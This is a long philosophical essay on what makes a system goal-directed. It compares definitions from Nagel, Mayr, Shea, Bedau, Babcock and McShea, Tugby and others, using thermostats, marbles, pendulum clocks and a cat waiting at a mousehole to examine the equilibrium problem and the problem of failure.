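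Artefacts can be goal-directed too. A Watt governor is a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and spread apart as the engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. Nagel considered an engine with a governor goal-directed with respect to a certain speed of its driving wheel. With the governor disconnected, the arms could have any spread at any engine speed.

Nagel also used goals to define functions. For him, calling something the kidneys' function presupposes a goal of the whole system to which the kidneys contribute. This definition would be circular if we had to know the parts' functions to identify the goal. Tugby points out that we don't, because we can put the system in different situations and see which outcome it keeps reaching. A physiologist could discover that blood stays at about 90% water without knowing what kidneys do.

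Bedau restates Nagel's idea in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its goal state, and restoring forces, which return it. The restoring forces come close to what Bauer calls counteractive constraints.

### What would happen under other conditions

The definitions above all depend, though not always explicitly, on what a system would do if conditions changed. For example, a thermostat that no draught ever reaches is still a thermostat, partly because of what it would do if the room got colder.

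In *The Teleological Modal Profile and Subjunctive Background of Organic Generation and Growth*, Stovall (2024) describes the growth of organisms as "subjunctively robust", meaning that it would follow its characteristic course under a variety of influences. For example, a fern that grew in one patch of damp soil would also have grown into a fern in another. In the terms used for the torpedo, growth is plastic if the organism would reach the same form from other starting points, and persistent if it would reach that form after various disturbances.

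Stovall sets out these conditionals in a two-dimensional array and applies it to ferns and cacti, and to cheetahs and gazelles. The aim is to explain what people mean when they call such activity purposive. Nagel allowed systems to be more or less directively organized, depending on how wide a range of variations they can compensate for, but set no minimum. For Stovall, the relevant influences are those characteristic of the species, which gives one way to set the range. A cactus then need not survive in a bog, nor a fern in a desert. This approach is hard to apply to thermostats, which have no species.

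The philosopher Michael Trestman calls the property *coherent dynamical convergence*. A system's behaviour converges if it leads to the same result from a range of starting conditions and despite a range of disturbances. Trestman thinks earlier definitions were too broad, so "coherent" restricts the term to convergence with a particular causal structure. Trestman also calls the property *implicit* goal-directedness, as distinct from explicit goal-directedness, which requires the system to represent its goal.

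Trestman also calls such results robust, in the engineering sense of being hard to disrupt. Robustness in this sense is broader than persistence. For example, antifreeze makes a car's cooling system more robust against cold by preventing the coolant from freezing, but it does not correct anything.

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, uses "robust" in a more exact sense. An output *F* is a *robust outcome function* of a system *S* if:

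1. *S* produces *F* in response to a range of different inputs, and
2. *S* produces *F* in a range of different relevant external conditions.

Shea's example is a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. It crawls along a thin branch in the wind, loses its balance, recovers, and gets past the collar meant to keep it out. If it falls to the ground, it can start again from there. Shea therefore treats many perturbations as new starting conditions, which largely removes the difference between persistence and plasticity.

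The inputs must differ in kind, and the system must be able to detect the difference. If a device does the same thing at 19.5°C, 20°C and 20.5°C, those temperatures count as one input. A change in temperature and a change in light could count as two. A ball that shook itself constantly would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but it would not qualify, because its shaking does not respond to anything.

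Russell's organisms use alternative means, and the philosopher Denis Walsh likewise requires a goal-directed system to do different things in different circumstances. Shea does not require this. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction, so that some land in a patch of light, does the same thing wherever the light is. Shea's definition still includes this behaviour, as long as the plant uses various cues about the season to time the seeds' release. It also includes automatic behaviour such as the frog's strike, provided that the frog strikes in response to different inputs and succeeds in a range of circumstances. The frog does not have to correct a strike that has already begun.

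### Teleonomy

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" in 1958. Biologists had been willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but reluctant to write that it came ashore to lay them, because this seemed to make the future eggs a cause of the journey. Pittendrigh suggested calling all end-directed systems teleonomic, so that biologists could describe their direction without implying that the future caused it. The word did not come with a new test for the property, and Okasha notes that those who adopted it did not all define it the same way.

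The biologist Ernst Mayr called a process teleonomic if it met two conditions. First, the process has an endpoint and stops when it gets there. A salmon stops homing when it reaches the stream where it hatched, and a bacterium stops swimming when it reaches an area with more oxygen. Second, an evolved program guides the process. Mayr was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA, though his "open" programs could also include what an animal learns.

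Neither condition is persistence. Mayr accepted that negative feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite perturbations, but he thought it only made the process more precise. He counted temperature regulation as teleonomic, although his endpoint, like the 1943 paper's "final condition", describes it poorly.

Barandiaran and Rama's definition, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also covers how an action begins and ends. The system must initiate the action in relation to a goal, compensate for perturbations or change strategy along the way, and end or continue the action in a way that is sensitive to the goal. Persistence and plasticity together are roughly the second requirement.

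Mayr's second condition changes which systems qualify. A knee jerk follows an evolved program, but Nagel thought it clearly was not goal-directed. Nagel also objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must judge by a process's behaviour when they call it goal-directed. Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, since how people recognize something need not be what makes it that thing. People recognize gold by its colour, for instance, but its colour does not make it gold. Okasha instead objects that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions. Which genes are active often depends on the environment, so it is doubtful that the genome is a program that starts and directs these processes.

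A teleonomic process's goal can differ from its selected function, the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The two are easy to confuse because Mayr's program is itself a product of selection. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them fairly constant, and an experimenter can use artificial lights to show that they are following the light. Wright thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton's target state is a level of light, but selection favoured the movement because of something that usually goes with that level of light. A definition based on selection would therefore pick out a different state from one based on correction.

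### "Goal-directed" in animal psychology

Psychologists who study animals use "goal-directed behaviour" in a different sense, to mean behaviour that results from the animal representing a goal, much as a person's actions result from beliefs and desires. They contrast it with instinct and habit. An insect flying towards a light is not goal-directed in this sense, although Nagel and Mayr would both have called its flight goal-directed. Okasha concludes that the two debates are about different concepts that share a name.

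The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for the psychological kind. The first is whether an action depends on the animal currently wanting the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then conditions it to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is only a habit. The second test is whether the action depends on what the animal has learned about cause and effect. If a different action starts to produce the food, the rat must be able to learn this. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn such changes.

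A system can have either property without the other. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and make long detours to reach them, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that they choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, so their flexible hunting, though it looks planned, does not show that they represent a plan. Conversely, someone who wants to learn the piano may take one lesson and give up. Taking the lesson was goal-directed in the psychological sense but showed little persistence.

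Okasha distinguishes a further use of "goal" in evolutionary biology, where researchers treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. For example, they may explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by supposing that the rats know these young will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The explanation concerns why the behaviour evolved, and does not imply that the rats have such thoughts or would find another way if something stopped them.

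Okasha doubts that the processes on Nagel's and Mayr's lists have much in common beyond reliably reaching an end. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. If anything unites these processes, Okasha suggests, it is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. Requiring such a state would exclude the travelling patterns in the Lenia simulation, which recover their form without any stored target. They would be persistent but not goal-directed in this sense.

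### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the same three outcomes: a thermostat keeping a room at its set temperature, a clock showing the right time, and a frog catching a fly with a single strike that it cannot correct in flight. The choice of outcome matters because a pendulum clock, for example, restores the width of its pendulum's swing after a small knock but not the time on its dial. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow, or seem to follow, from the definition but are not recorded here as the author's own.

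| Author | Label | What must be true of the system | Thermostat | Clock | Frog's strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Purposeful behaviour | An observer may interpret its active behaviour as directed to a final condition | Yes (inferred) | No | Yes, but without feedback |
| Russell | Directive activity | It is an organism that persists towards an end and uses alternative means | No, because it is not alive (inferred) | No (inferred) | Doubtful, because nothing corrects the strike (inferred) |
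| Braithwaite | Plasticity | It reaches the outcome under more than one set of outside conditions | Yes (inferred) | No, unless trivial differences count (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Sommerhoff | Directive correlation | An earlier variable fits its response to the circumstances so that the outcome follows | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Nagel | Directive organization | Its parts compensate for changes that would take it out of the goal state | Yes (inferred from the steam-engine governor) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
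| Pittendrigh | Teleonomic system | It is end-directed, by no stated test | Yes (inferred) | Unclear | Yes (inferred) |
| Mayr | Teleonomic process | An evolved program guides it to an endpoint | No (inferred) | Yes, according to Nagel, though a clock has no evolved program | Yes (inferred) |
| Trestman | Coherent dynamical convergence | Different conditions lead to the same result through the right causal structure | Probably (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unclear |
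| Shea | Robust outcome function | It produces the outcome for different inputs and in different external conditions | Yes, if "too cold" and "too warm" are different inputs (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, if it meets both conditions |
| Stovall | Subjunctive robustness | It is an organism whose activity would take its characteristic course under various influences | Not covered (inferred) | Not covered (inferred) | Unclear |
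| Dickinson | Goal-directed action | Its action depends on wanting the outcome and on learning what causes it | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unclear without tests on frogs |

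## Marbles, pendulums and other doubtful cases

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back down, so it seems to be both plastic and persistent. Yet hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. A pendulum hanging in air raises the same problem, because its bob always comes to rest at the lowest point, whichever way a gust pushes it.

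Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the *equilibrium problem*. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is persistent and plastic, and thought that if all of them counted as goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that broken devices would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's wiring fails in winter, the room settles near the outdoor temperature and returns to it after someone briefly lights a fire, so the room would count as directed at being cold. The problem matters for norms too. If reaching a target flexibly is enough to give a system a standard of its own, a marble that gets stuck halfway down the bowl has done something incorrectly.

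### A source of energy

Rosenblueth and colleagues' scheme offers a way to exclude marbles, though they did not discuss that case. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object itself powers it. The energy may have come from outside earlier, as long as the object stored it and the input does not power the output directly.

Lifting a 5-gram marble 4 centimetres up the side of a bowl takes about two thousandths of a joule, and rolling back down releases the same amount. The marble's behaviour could be called passive because the hand supplied this energy, or active because the marble stored it, as a wound spring does. Strictly, the energy belongs to the marble and the Earth together, because it depends on the distance between them. The behaviour is therefore passive if the object is the marble alone, and arguably active if it includes the bowl and the Earth.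 The same is true of a pendulum and of a clock that runs on a falling weight.

Even with the boundary settled, the test excludes some devices that correct their errors. *The Engineering of Purpose* mentions the fantail, which kept windmills facing the wind in eighteenth-century England and Scotland. It is a small wheel of vanes set at right angles to the main sails. When the wind shifts, it catches the vanes, and they turn the top of the mill until the sails face the wind again. All its energy comes from the wind, so by the 1943 test the fantail is as passive as a soaring bird and cannot be purposeful. Yet it turns the mill towards the wind much as a torpedo turns towards a ship. Shea's self-shaking ball passes the test although it responds to nothing, so the source of a system's energy does not show whether the system corrects its errors.

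Without the energy test, the 1943 definition excludes little. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object is behaving whenever other things move around it. Taylor also noticed that a purposeful object is supposed to reach "a definite correlation" with something else, but the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and doesn't define it. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, as some mutual relation between two things. In that sense, a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a correlation in time with an event, and a marble at the bottom of a bowl has reached one in space.

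Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply included an example that Cziko later placed at the head of *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. They aimed the example at people who think that only something with a mind can have a purpose. It also suggests an answer to the example of the New Year's Eve clock. The car turns after the man if he dodges, but the clock would have broken down at the same moment even if the country had moved its midnight by an hour. The marble is harder to dismiss in this way, because it rolls to the new lowest point if someone tilts the bowl.

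Taylor granted in a rejoinder that his opponents had clarified their position, but he still thought it difficult to identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Almost any outcome a process reaches can be made to look like its goal. Taylor's own account of purpose relied on belief and desire in a broad sense. In this sense, someone whose chair collapses had believed it would hold, even if they had never thought about the chair. This account would exclude the marble, but presumably also the torpedo and the thermostat.

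### Variables that can vary independently

Nagel wanted to count the thermostat as goal-directed but not the marble. Following Sommerhoff, he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be "orthogonal", or independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

For a marble at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl, the force towards the bottom is approximately

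*F* = −*mgx*/*R*

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *R* is the radius of the bowl. The minus sign means that the force acts against the displacement. A marble 2 centimetres from the bottom feels twice the force that it feels at 1 centimetre, and it can't be at 2 centimetres and feel the force that belongs to 1. Displacement and restoring force therefore fail Nagel's condition. The same equation holds for a pendulum, with *R* as the length of its string.

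In the system that controls the water in a mammal's blood, the kidneys could remove 6 units an hour while the muscles released 2 units, 5 units or none. No law of physics connects the two rates at a given moment. They come to match only because the organs respond to the blood. Nagel's condition is meant to separate compensation produced by a system's organization from a balance that follows directly from physical law.

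Okasha calls the condition somewhat obscure. One reason is that it doesn't specify which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six readings and finds a counterexample to each.

A condition that only requires at least two independent variables excludes a simple pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, yet the rubber band does not give the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums have some extra variable of this kind, such as air resistance. Requiring two independent restoring forces would still include a steel bob swinging above a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring those forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood.

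Another reading requires the restoring variables to be independent of the deflecting ones, such as the push that moves the marble. This excludes all the pendulums, but also thermostats, which work by making the heat supplied depend on the heat lost. Nagel answered by disregarding any dependence that the system itself produces. The arms of a Watt governor can have any spread when disconnected from the engine, so their usual dependence on the engine's speed must come from the linkage and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that a bowl is a structure too. If someone shatters it, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that brings the marble back.

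I think the shattered bowl is less damaging than Bedau supposes. A disconnected governor still has arms whose spread can be wrong for the engine's speed, whereas a marble on a flat floor has no restoring force left to vary. Nagel's defenders could therefore require the restoring variable to have a state of its own that responds to the displacement but could also be set wrongly while the displacement stayed the same. For example, someone can jam a car's throttle open when the car is already going too fast, or hold a torpedo's rudder over to the wrong side. The marble has nothing comparable that someone could set wrongly without moving or reshaping the bowl.

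This version also excludes Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, because their extra parts do not respond to where the bob is. In one, the length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a waterfall powers a magnet under the bob, but neither the traffic nor the magnet's power supply changes with the bob's position. Bedau uses this pendulum to show that complicated causes do not create a goal, which seems right. However, this version might exclude the travelling patterns in the Lenia simulation along with the marble, since they recover without a separate part that corrects them. Bedau also believes that for any condition of this kind, someone could contrive a system that meets it without having a goal, and proposes that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour has no value.

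Nagel also accepted that whether two variables are independent, as his condition requires, depends on which laws of nature one takes into account. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they believed that each kind of thing had a natural place. As physics improved, such processes lost that status. Nagel left it open whether the present distinction always has an objective basis. By 1977 he required that no *known* law connect the variables, and according to Suppes he regarded this as an honest admission about the state of science. But if physiologists discovered a law directly connecting the kidneys' rate with the muscles', the system would stop being goal-directed by this definition, even though no animal's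 body had changed.

### Counting the marble as goal-directed

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, take the opposite approach and count the marble as goal-directed. In their *field theory*, a larger field contains a goal-directed entity and guides it. A sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The field is there wherever the turtle goes, so the turtle can start from many places and find its way again if a current carries it off course. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) say that the field for a homing torpedo is the sound that spreads from the ship.

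The theory distinguishes three levels, with the field at the top, the guided entity in the middle, and the entity's own mechanisms, such as the turtle's brain, at the bottom. The mechanisms make the movement possible, but only the field directs it. A field here can be any physically extended structure that contains an entity and acts on it consistently, even one that physicists would not call a field.

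Babcock and McShea discuss dung beetles, which roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal them. When researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, those beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. Even a population of mosquitoes can be a field. In the Alaskan Arctic, mosquitoes can take an estimated 300 millilitres of blood a day from a caribou, and herds tend to move towards areas with fewer mosquitoes. Mosquito density guides the herd much as a chemical gradient guides a cell.

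Fields can also be solid. The sloping bank of a lake directs rain into the lake, and the sides of a bowl direct a ball to the bottom. Babcock and McShea count the ball as goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. By the same reasoning, a falling stone may count to a small degree, since the Earth's gravitational field surrounds it and it keeps falling if it bounces off a ledge. McShea and Babcock deny that a thrown ball is persistent, because it does not return to its original path after a gust deflects it. The two judgments are compatible, since the first is about reaching the ground and the second is about following a particular path.

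Field theory does not need a condition that excludes every marble and pendulum, and it gives researchers something specific to look for. Even complete knowledge of a dung beetle's nerves would not explain its straight path to someone who didn't know that the beetle was using the sky. Babcock and McShea make a similar argument about flatworms. Researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, which then grew a head at each end. When they cut off both heads, two more grew, although the worm's genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field in the body, and not the genes alone, guides the regrowth.

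The account's main drawback is its breadth. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which scientists readily use. This is a fair defence of the word "field", but it doesn't answer Nagel's worry about "goal-directed", a term that is supposed to distinguish some systems from others.

Calling the marble minimally goal-directed helps only if it scores low on some scale of goal-directedness. On Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, a marble sliding slowly through syrup to the bottom of a bowl would get the top score, far above their bacteria. The marble is minimally complex, but complexity is a different property from goal-directedness. And if goal-directedness is sufficient for being under a norm, raindrops are under norms, if only faintly. Bauer accepts norms in some non-living systems, but few people would extend them to raindrops.

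It is also unclear how a field could determine the target. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches may swim through the same magnetic field and head for different places, so something in each turtle must help determine where it is going. A bowl determines where a marble comes to rest without any such contribution from the marble. Babcock and McShea can say that the turtle has more complex mechanisms, but complexity seems less important here than the fact that the turtle's own state helps set the target.

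### Two variables in one clock

Friction and air resistance reduce the swing of an ordinary pendulum until it stops. A pendulum clock prevents this with an *escapement*, a toothed wheel and a catch, powered by a spring or a falling weight. With each swing, the pendulum lets the wheel turn by a fixed amount, which moves the hands, and the wheel gives the pendulum a small push.

Suppose that resistance takes away a tenth of the width of the swing each minute, and the escapement adds 0.4 degrees. If *A*(*n*) is the width after *n* minutes, then

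*A*(*n*+1) = 0.9 *A*(*n*) + 0.4

The width settles at 4 degrees, where the loss equals the gain. If someone pushes the pendulum out to 6 degrees, the width falls to 5.8, 5.62 and then about 5.46. If someone narrows the swing to 2 degrees, it widens to 2.2 and then 2.38. Either way, the difference from 4 degrees shrinks by a tenth each minute, just as the error of the steering device would with *k* = 0.1. The clock therefore restores the width of its swing, although no part of it measures that width. This works only within a limited range, because a real escapement stops working if the swing is too narrow.

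The clock's hands are different, because each swing moves them forward by the same amount whether or not they show the right time. When warm weather lengthens the pendulum by one part in ten thousand, the clock loses about four seconds a day, and it doesn't regain the lost time when the weather cools.

A radio-controlled clock receives a time signal, often once a night, compares it with its own time and corrects its display. If someone sets the clock five minutes slow, it will be right again after the next signal, as long as it is within range of the transmitter. Strictly, its target is the broadcast time, so if the transmitter sent the wrong time, a clock that had been right would change to match it.

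| Device | Variable | What happens after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in air | Position of the bob | It returns to the lowest point |
| Imaginary pendulum without friction | Width of the swing | It keeps the new width |
| Pendulum clock | Width of the swing | It returns to the usual width |
| Pendulum clock | Displayed time | It keeps the error |
| Radio-controlled clock | Displayed time | It returns to the broadcast time at the next signal |

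Rosenblueth and colleagues were therefore right about the clock's hands, but a pendulum clock is persistent in the width of its swing. If correction alone gave a system its standards, the clock would have a standard for that width but none for the time it shows, which is what its owner cares about.

### What depends on the observer

If the verdict depends on which variable someone chooses, goal-directedness may depend on the observer. Inés Samengo (2017) argues for this from physics in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. When many starting states lead to the same goal, the final state no longer shows where the system started, so information seems to disappear. But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so the information must have passed into parts of the world that the observer's description leaves out.

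A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom whether it starts on the left or the right, but each path warms different parts of the bowl and stirs the air differently. A description of every molecule would therefore show that the two starting points lead to different final states. The convergence appears only in a description that leaves out most of these details.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Other writers had proposed that an agent must be a distinct individual, originate its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adapt its behaviour. Abel and colleagues argue that a system has each of these properties only relative to a frame of reference. The energy test raised the same issue, since whether the marble was a source of energy depended on whether the Earth was part of the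 system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and rules out any objective measurement.

Okasha considers a psychological version of this view. Many studies suggest that people have an inbuilt tendency, from a young age, to see intentions and purposes where there are none. Perhaps a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the immune system's production of T cells seem to belong together only because they all remind us of an agent with an aim. Suppes reports Nagel's related point that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles about which quantities a system minimizes or maximizes. We can make good predictions by saying that the marble seeks the state of lowest potential energy. So being able to describe a system in terms of goals is weak evidence that it has any.

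A cruder version makes goal-directedness depend on whether anyone is interested in the outcome. Bedau objects that, on this view, there would be no goal-directed systems without people, and organisms that nobody has discovered would have no goals. A marble would also have the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl if someone cared deeply about it getting there.

The strongest reply to the more careful versions is that, once an observer has chosen a variable and a range, whether the system compensates is a matter of fact. For example, an observer might choose the width of the pendulum's swing as the variable and 3.9 to 4.1 degrees as the target range, consider pushes that widen the swing by up to 2 degrees, and allow half an hour for recovery. According to the equation above, the clock passes this test, because the swing is back in range after 29 minutes even with the largest push. It fails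 if only ten minutes are allowed, because the swing could still be about 4.7 degrees wide. The observer chose the variable, the range, the pushes and the time limit, but anyone who applied the same test would get the same result, whether or not they cared about clocks.

Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger on a train may be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Samengo's argument shows that whether something converges depends on how it is described, but a description that leaves out the molecules is not false, and the marble's position does converge. If Abel and colleagues are right that agency needs a frame of reference, different frames may give different answers, but it does not follow that an observer can choose the answer directly.

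The reply has two limits. First, as Okasha argues, a system's actual behaviour is consistent with many different goals. A torpedo heading for the only ship in the area is also heading for the source of the noise and the largest piece of steel nearby, and any of these could be its goal. A noisy decoy or a silent ship would help to separate them, as Powers's piece of cardboard separated the bars, but some possible goals may change together in every test anyone can perform. Okasha therefore prefers to look for a representation of the goal inside the system.

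The other limit is that facts about compensation do not settle whether compensating is the same as having a goal. An experimenter could tilt the bowl, heat it or replace it with a deeper one, and the marble would still roll to the lowest point. That result would be as objective as any about a torpedo, but it would not settle whether the marble has a goal.

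## Systems that miss their targets

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. Most people would say that the cat was trying to catch a mouse and failed. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example in 1963 against definitions like Braithwaite's, which have trouble explaining what makes a mouse the cat's goal when no mouse ever appears. Tugby calls this the *problem of failure*. A target state can supply a norm only if a system can have the target and miss it, because a standard that nothing could fail to meet would not separate correct performances from incorrect ones.

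Braithwaite's definition identifies a system's target from its record of successes in various conditions. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories. They can identify the target of a rat that has found the food from every entrance to a maze, but not that of a kitten that has never caught anything or a machine that always overshoots. An older cat's record doesn't help much either, because it probably includes birds and bowls of cream as well as mice.

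Scheffler considered whether Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behaviour reach the goal. But then a cat's crouching would fit too many goals, since a cat that wanted a bird might crouch in the same way. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If goals consist in patterns of behaviour, and the crying fits all three goals equally well, the parents may have no fact to discover about which one he had.

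Some targets do not exist, as when scientists search for a chemical element that isn't there. No route leads to such a target, let alone several. Appealing to negative feedback seems to make the problem worse, because on one understanding of it, the system corrects itself using signals from the target, and a nonexistent target sends none.

System-property theorists can't reply that the cat wants a mouse, for the same reason that they can't appeal to a designer's intention.

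### What the cat would have done

Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that the natural remedy is to consider what a system would do as well as what it does. On this *counterfactual* analysis, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, changing its movements as necessary if the mouse ran. The cat can then have a goal even though the hole is empty, and the definition doesn't mention goals or desires. Nagel himself sometimes wrote in these terms.

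Tugby shows that the simple version fails. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon, so it would ignore the mouse. The conditional is therefore false, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse. The same problem arises with Scheffler's other animal, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose when the door opened and decide to stay in.

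Philosophers had the same trouble defining dispositions such as fragility. One might define a wire as live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but no current would flow on contact, so the definition wrongly counts it as not live. The salmon likewise removes the cat's goal just as the test begins.

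David Lewis proposed a revised definition of dispositions in 1997. A fink usually changes the intrinsic property responsible for an object's disposition, so Lewis defined the disposition by what would happen if the object kept that property for long enough. In outline, an object is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if it has some intrinsic property *B* at *t* such that, if it received *s* and kept *B* until some later time *t*′, then *s* and *B* together would cause *r*.

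For the cat, *s* is the appearance of a mouse, *r* is catching it, and *B* is whatever physical and psychological condition underlies the hunting. The salmon changes that condition, so Lewis's definition excludes the case. Tugby leaves open exactly which properties *B* should include, but the choice matters because if *B* is the cat's desire for a mouse, the definition relies on goals again. A system-property theorist would have to describe *B* differently, perhaps as a state of the cat's brain.

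Tugby's own reason for finding the repair insufficient is that some interference does not change a system internally. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, apparently without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties. In Douglas Ehring's example, a bird of prey has the goal of killing but systematically misses and only wounds its prey. Tugby suggests that strange shadows cast by the prey might be disorienting it. The bird could keep every relevant internal property and still not kill, so the repaired conditional about killing is false. The conditional about wounding is true, so the analysis also wrongly implies that wounding is the bird's goal.

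A system-property theorist could question this example because it stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill. If the bird would only ever wound its prey, whatever its surroundings, it is unclear why killing should be its goal. If the shadows occur only in one valley, the bird would kill elsewhere, and a definition that covered many situations could account for that. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed a similar approach to dispositions, which requires that the response occur in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby considers this one of the more promising proposals, though it also faces problems.

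A bowl of cream is a harder case because the cat would go for cream in nearly every situation where cream appeared, so the analysis implies that its crouching is directed at cream. One could answer that crouching by a hole makes a cat more likely to catch a mouse but no more likely to get cream. This answer seems promising because it connects the goal with what the cat is doing, but it would not distinguish a mouse from a vole that might come out of the same hole.

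Woodfield suggested a more general clause on Braithwaite's behalf. It requires only that the behaviour *would* have reached its outcome without obstacles, where the absence of something essential also counts as an obstacle. The salmon, the shadows and the lack of a mouse would then all be obstacles.

Obstacles are hard to define. Nobody could list everything that might keep a cat from a mouse. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of any outcome. Limiting the test to "ideal" conditions has a similar defect. Deep cold outside the cave is a bad condition for a dog that is trying to get out, but we have to know what the dog is trying to do before we can call the cold bad. Tugby takes these failures as a reason to look elsewhere, but does not claim to have proved that no counterfactual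 analysis could work.

A reductive theory must also explain what makes the conditionals true. It has to say that the dog has the goal of leaving because it would go through an open door, rather than the reverse. Tugby doubts that a theory can do this without relying on goals somewhere. There is a fairly good reply, at least for machines. A thermostat's wiring makes it true that the heating would come on if the room cooled, and one can describe the wiring without mentioning a goal.

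### Goals as powers

Tugby reverses the order of explanation. Many philosophers now think a disposition is a real property of a thing, a *power*, and that conditionals about the thing are true because it has the power. A power is directed at a particular outcome, its *manifestation*, even if that outcome never occurs. For example, a cube of salt is soluble even if it stays dry forever.

The version Tugby develops comes from the philosopher Kroll, who takes this directedness as basic and does not try to define it. When a power is activated, it either manifests at once or begins a process that would lead to its manifestation if uninterrupted. For Tugby, a complex system is goal-directed when it has plastic and persistent powers. A heat-seeking missile in storage has such a power in latent form, and launching the missile activates it. The missile has this power even if it fails to reach its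 target. Likewise, the bird of prey has the power to kill as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology, even if shadows always spoil its attacks.

It may seem mysterious that a missile's state could be directed at an event that never happens. Tugby answers that the power is directed at a *type* of event, and that types exist as abstract objects even if no event of that type ever takes place. This is a form of Platonism, which other defenders of powers try to avoid. Tugby thinks it can also accommodate some impossible goals, such as accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Logically impossible goals, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture, are harder to accommodate, and Tugby leaves open whether they need a separate account.

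The power account explains well how a system can fail and still have a goal, but it is less helpful about which goal the system has. A cat has the power to catch mice, the power to catch birds and the power to find its way to cream, and all of them are plastic and persistent. Tugby's notion of an *immediate* power does not single out one of these. A benevolent doctor is physically able to commit murder but lacks the immediate power to do so, because the doctor would first have to change psychologically. A cat needs no such change to go after cream. Probably only the mouse-catching power is active while the cat crouches, but saying so restates what Scheffler wanted explained.

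### Goals as inner representations

Other cybernetic theorists, including Frederick Adams and R. J. Faber, hold that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In Adams's view, a feedback system compares its present state with this representation, so it does not need a signal from the target. The position of a thermostat's dial represents a temperature even if the boiler is too weak to reach it. People can also search for a non-existent element, because they can represent it. Similarly, some state of the cat's brain represents a mouse and not cream.

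Adams and Mele (1987), in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, apply the cybernetic approach to human action. An intention guides and sustains a person's bodily movements, and perception provides feedback about those movements. Adams and Mele hoped eventually for a unified model of goal-directed behaviour that could be modified for different types of system.

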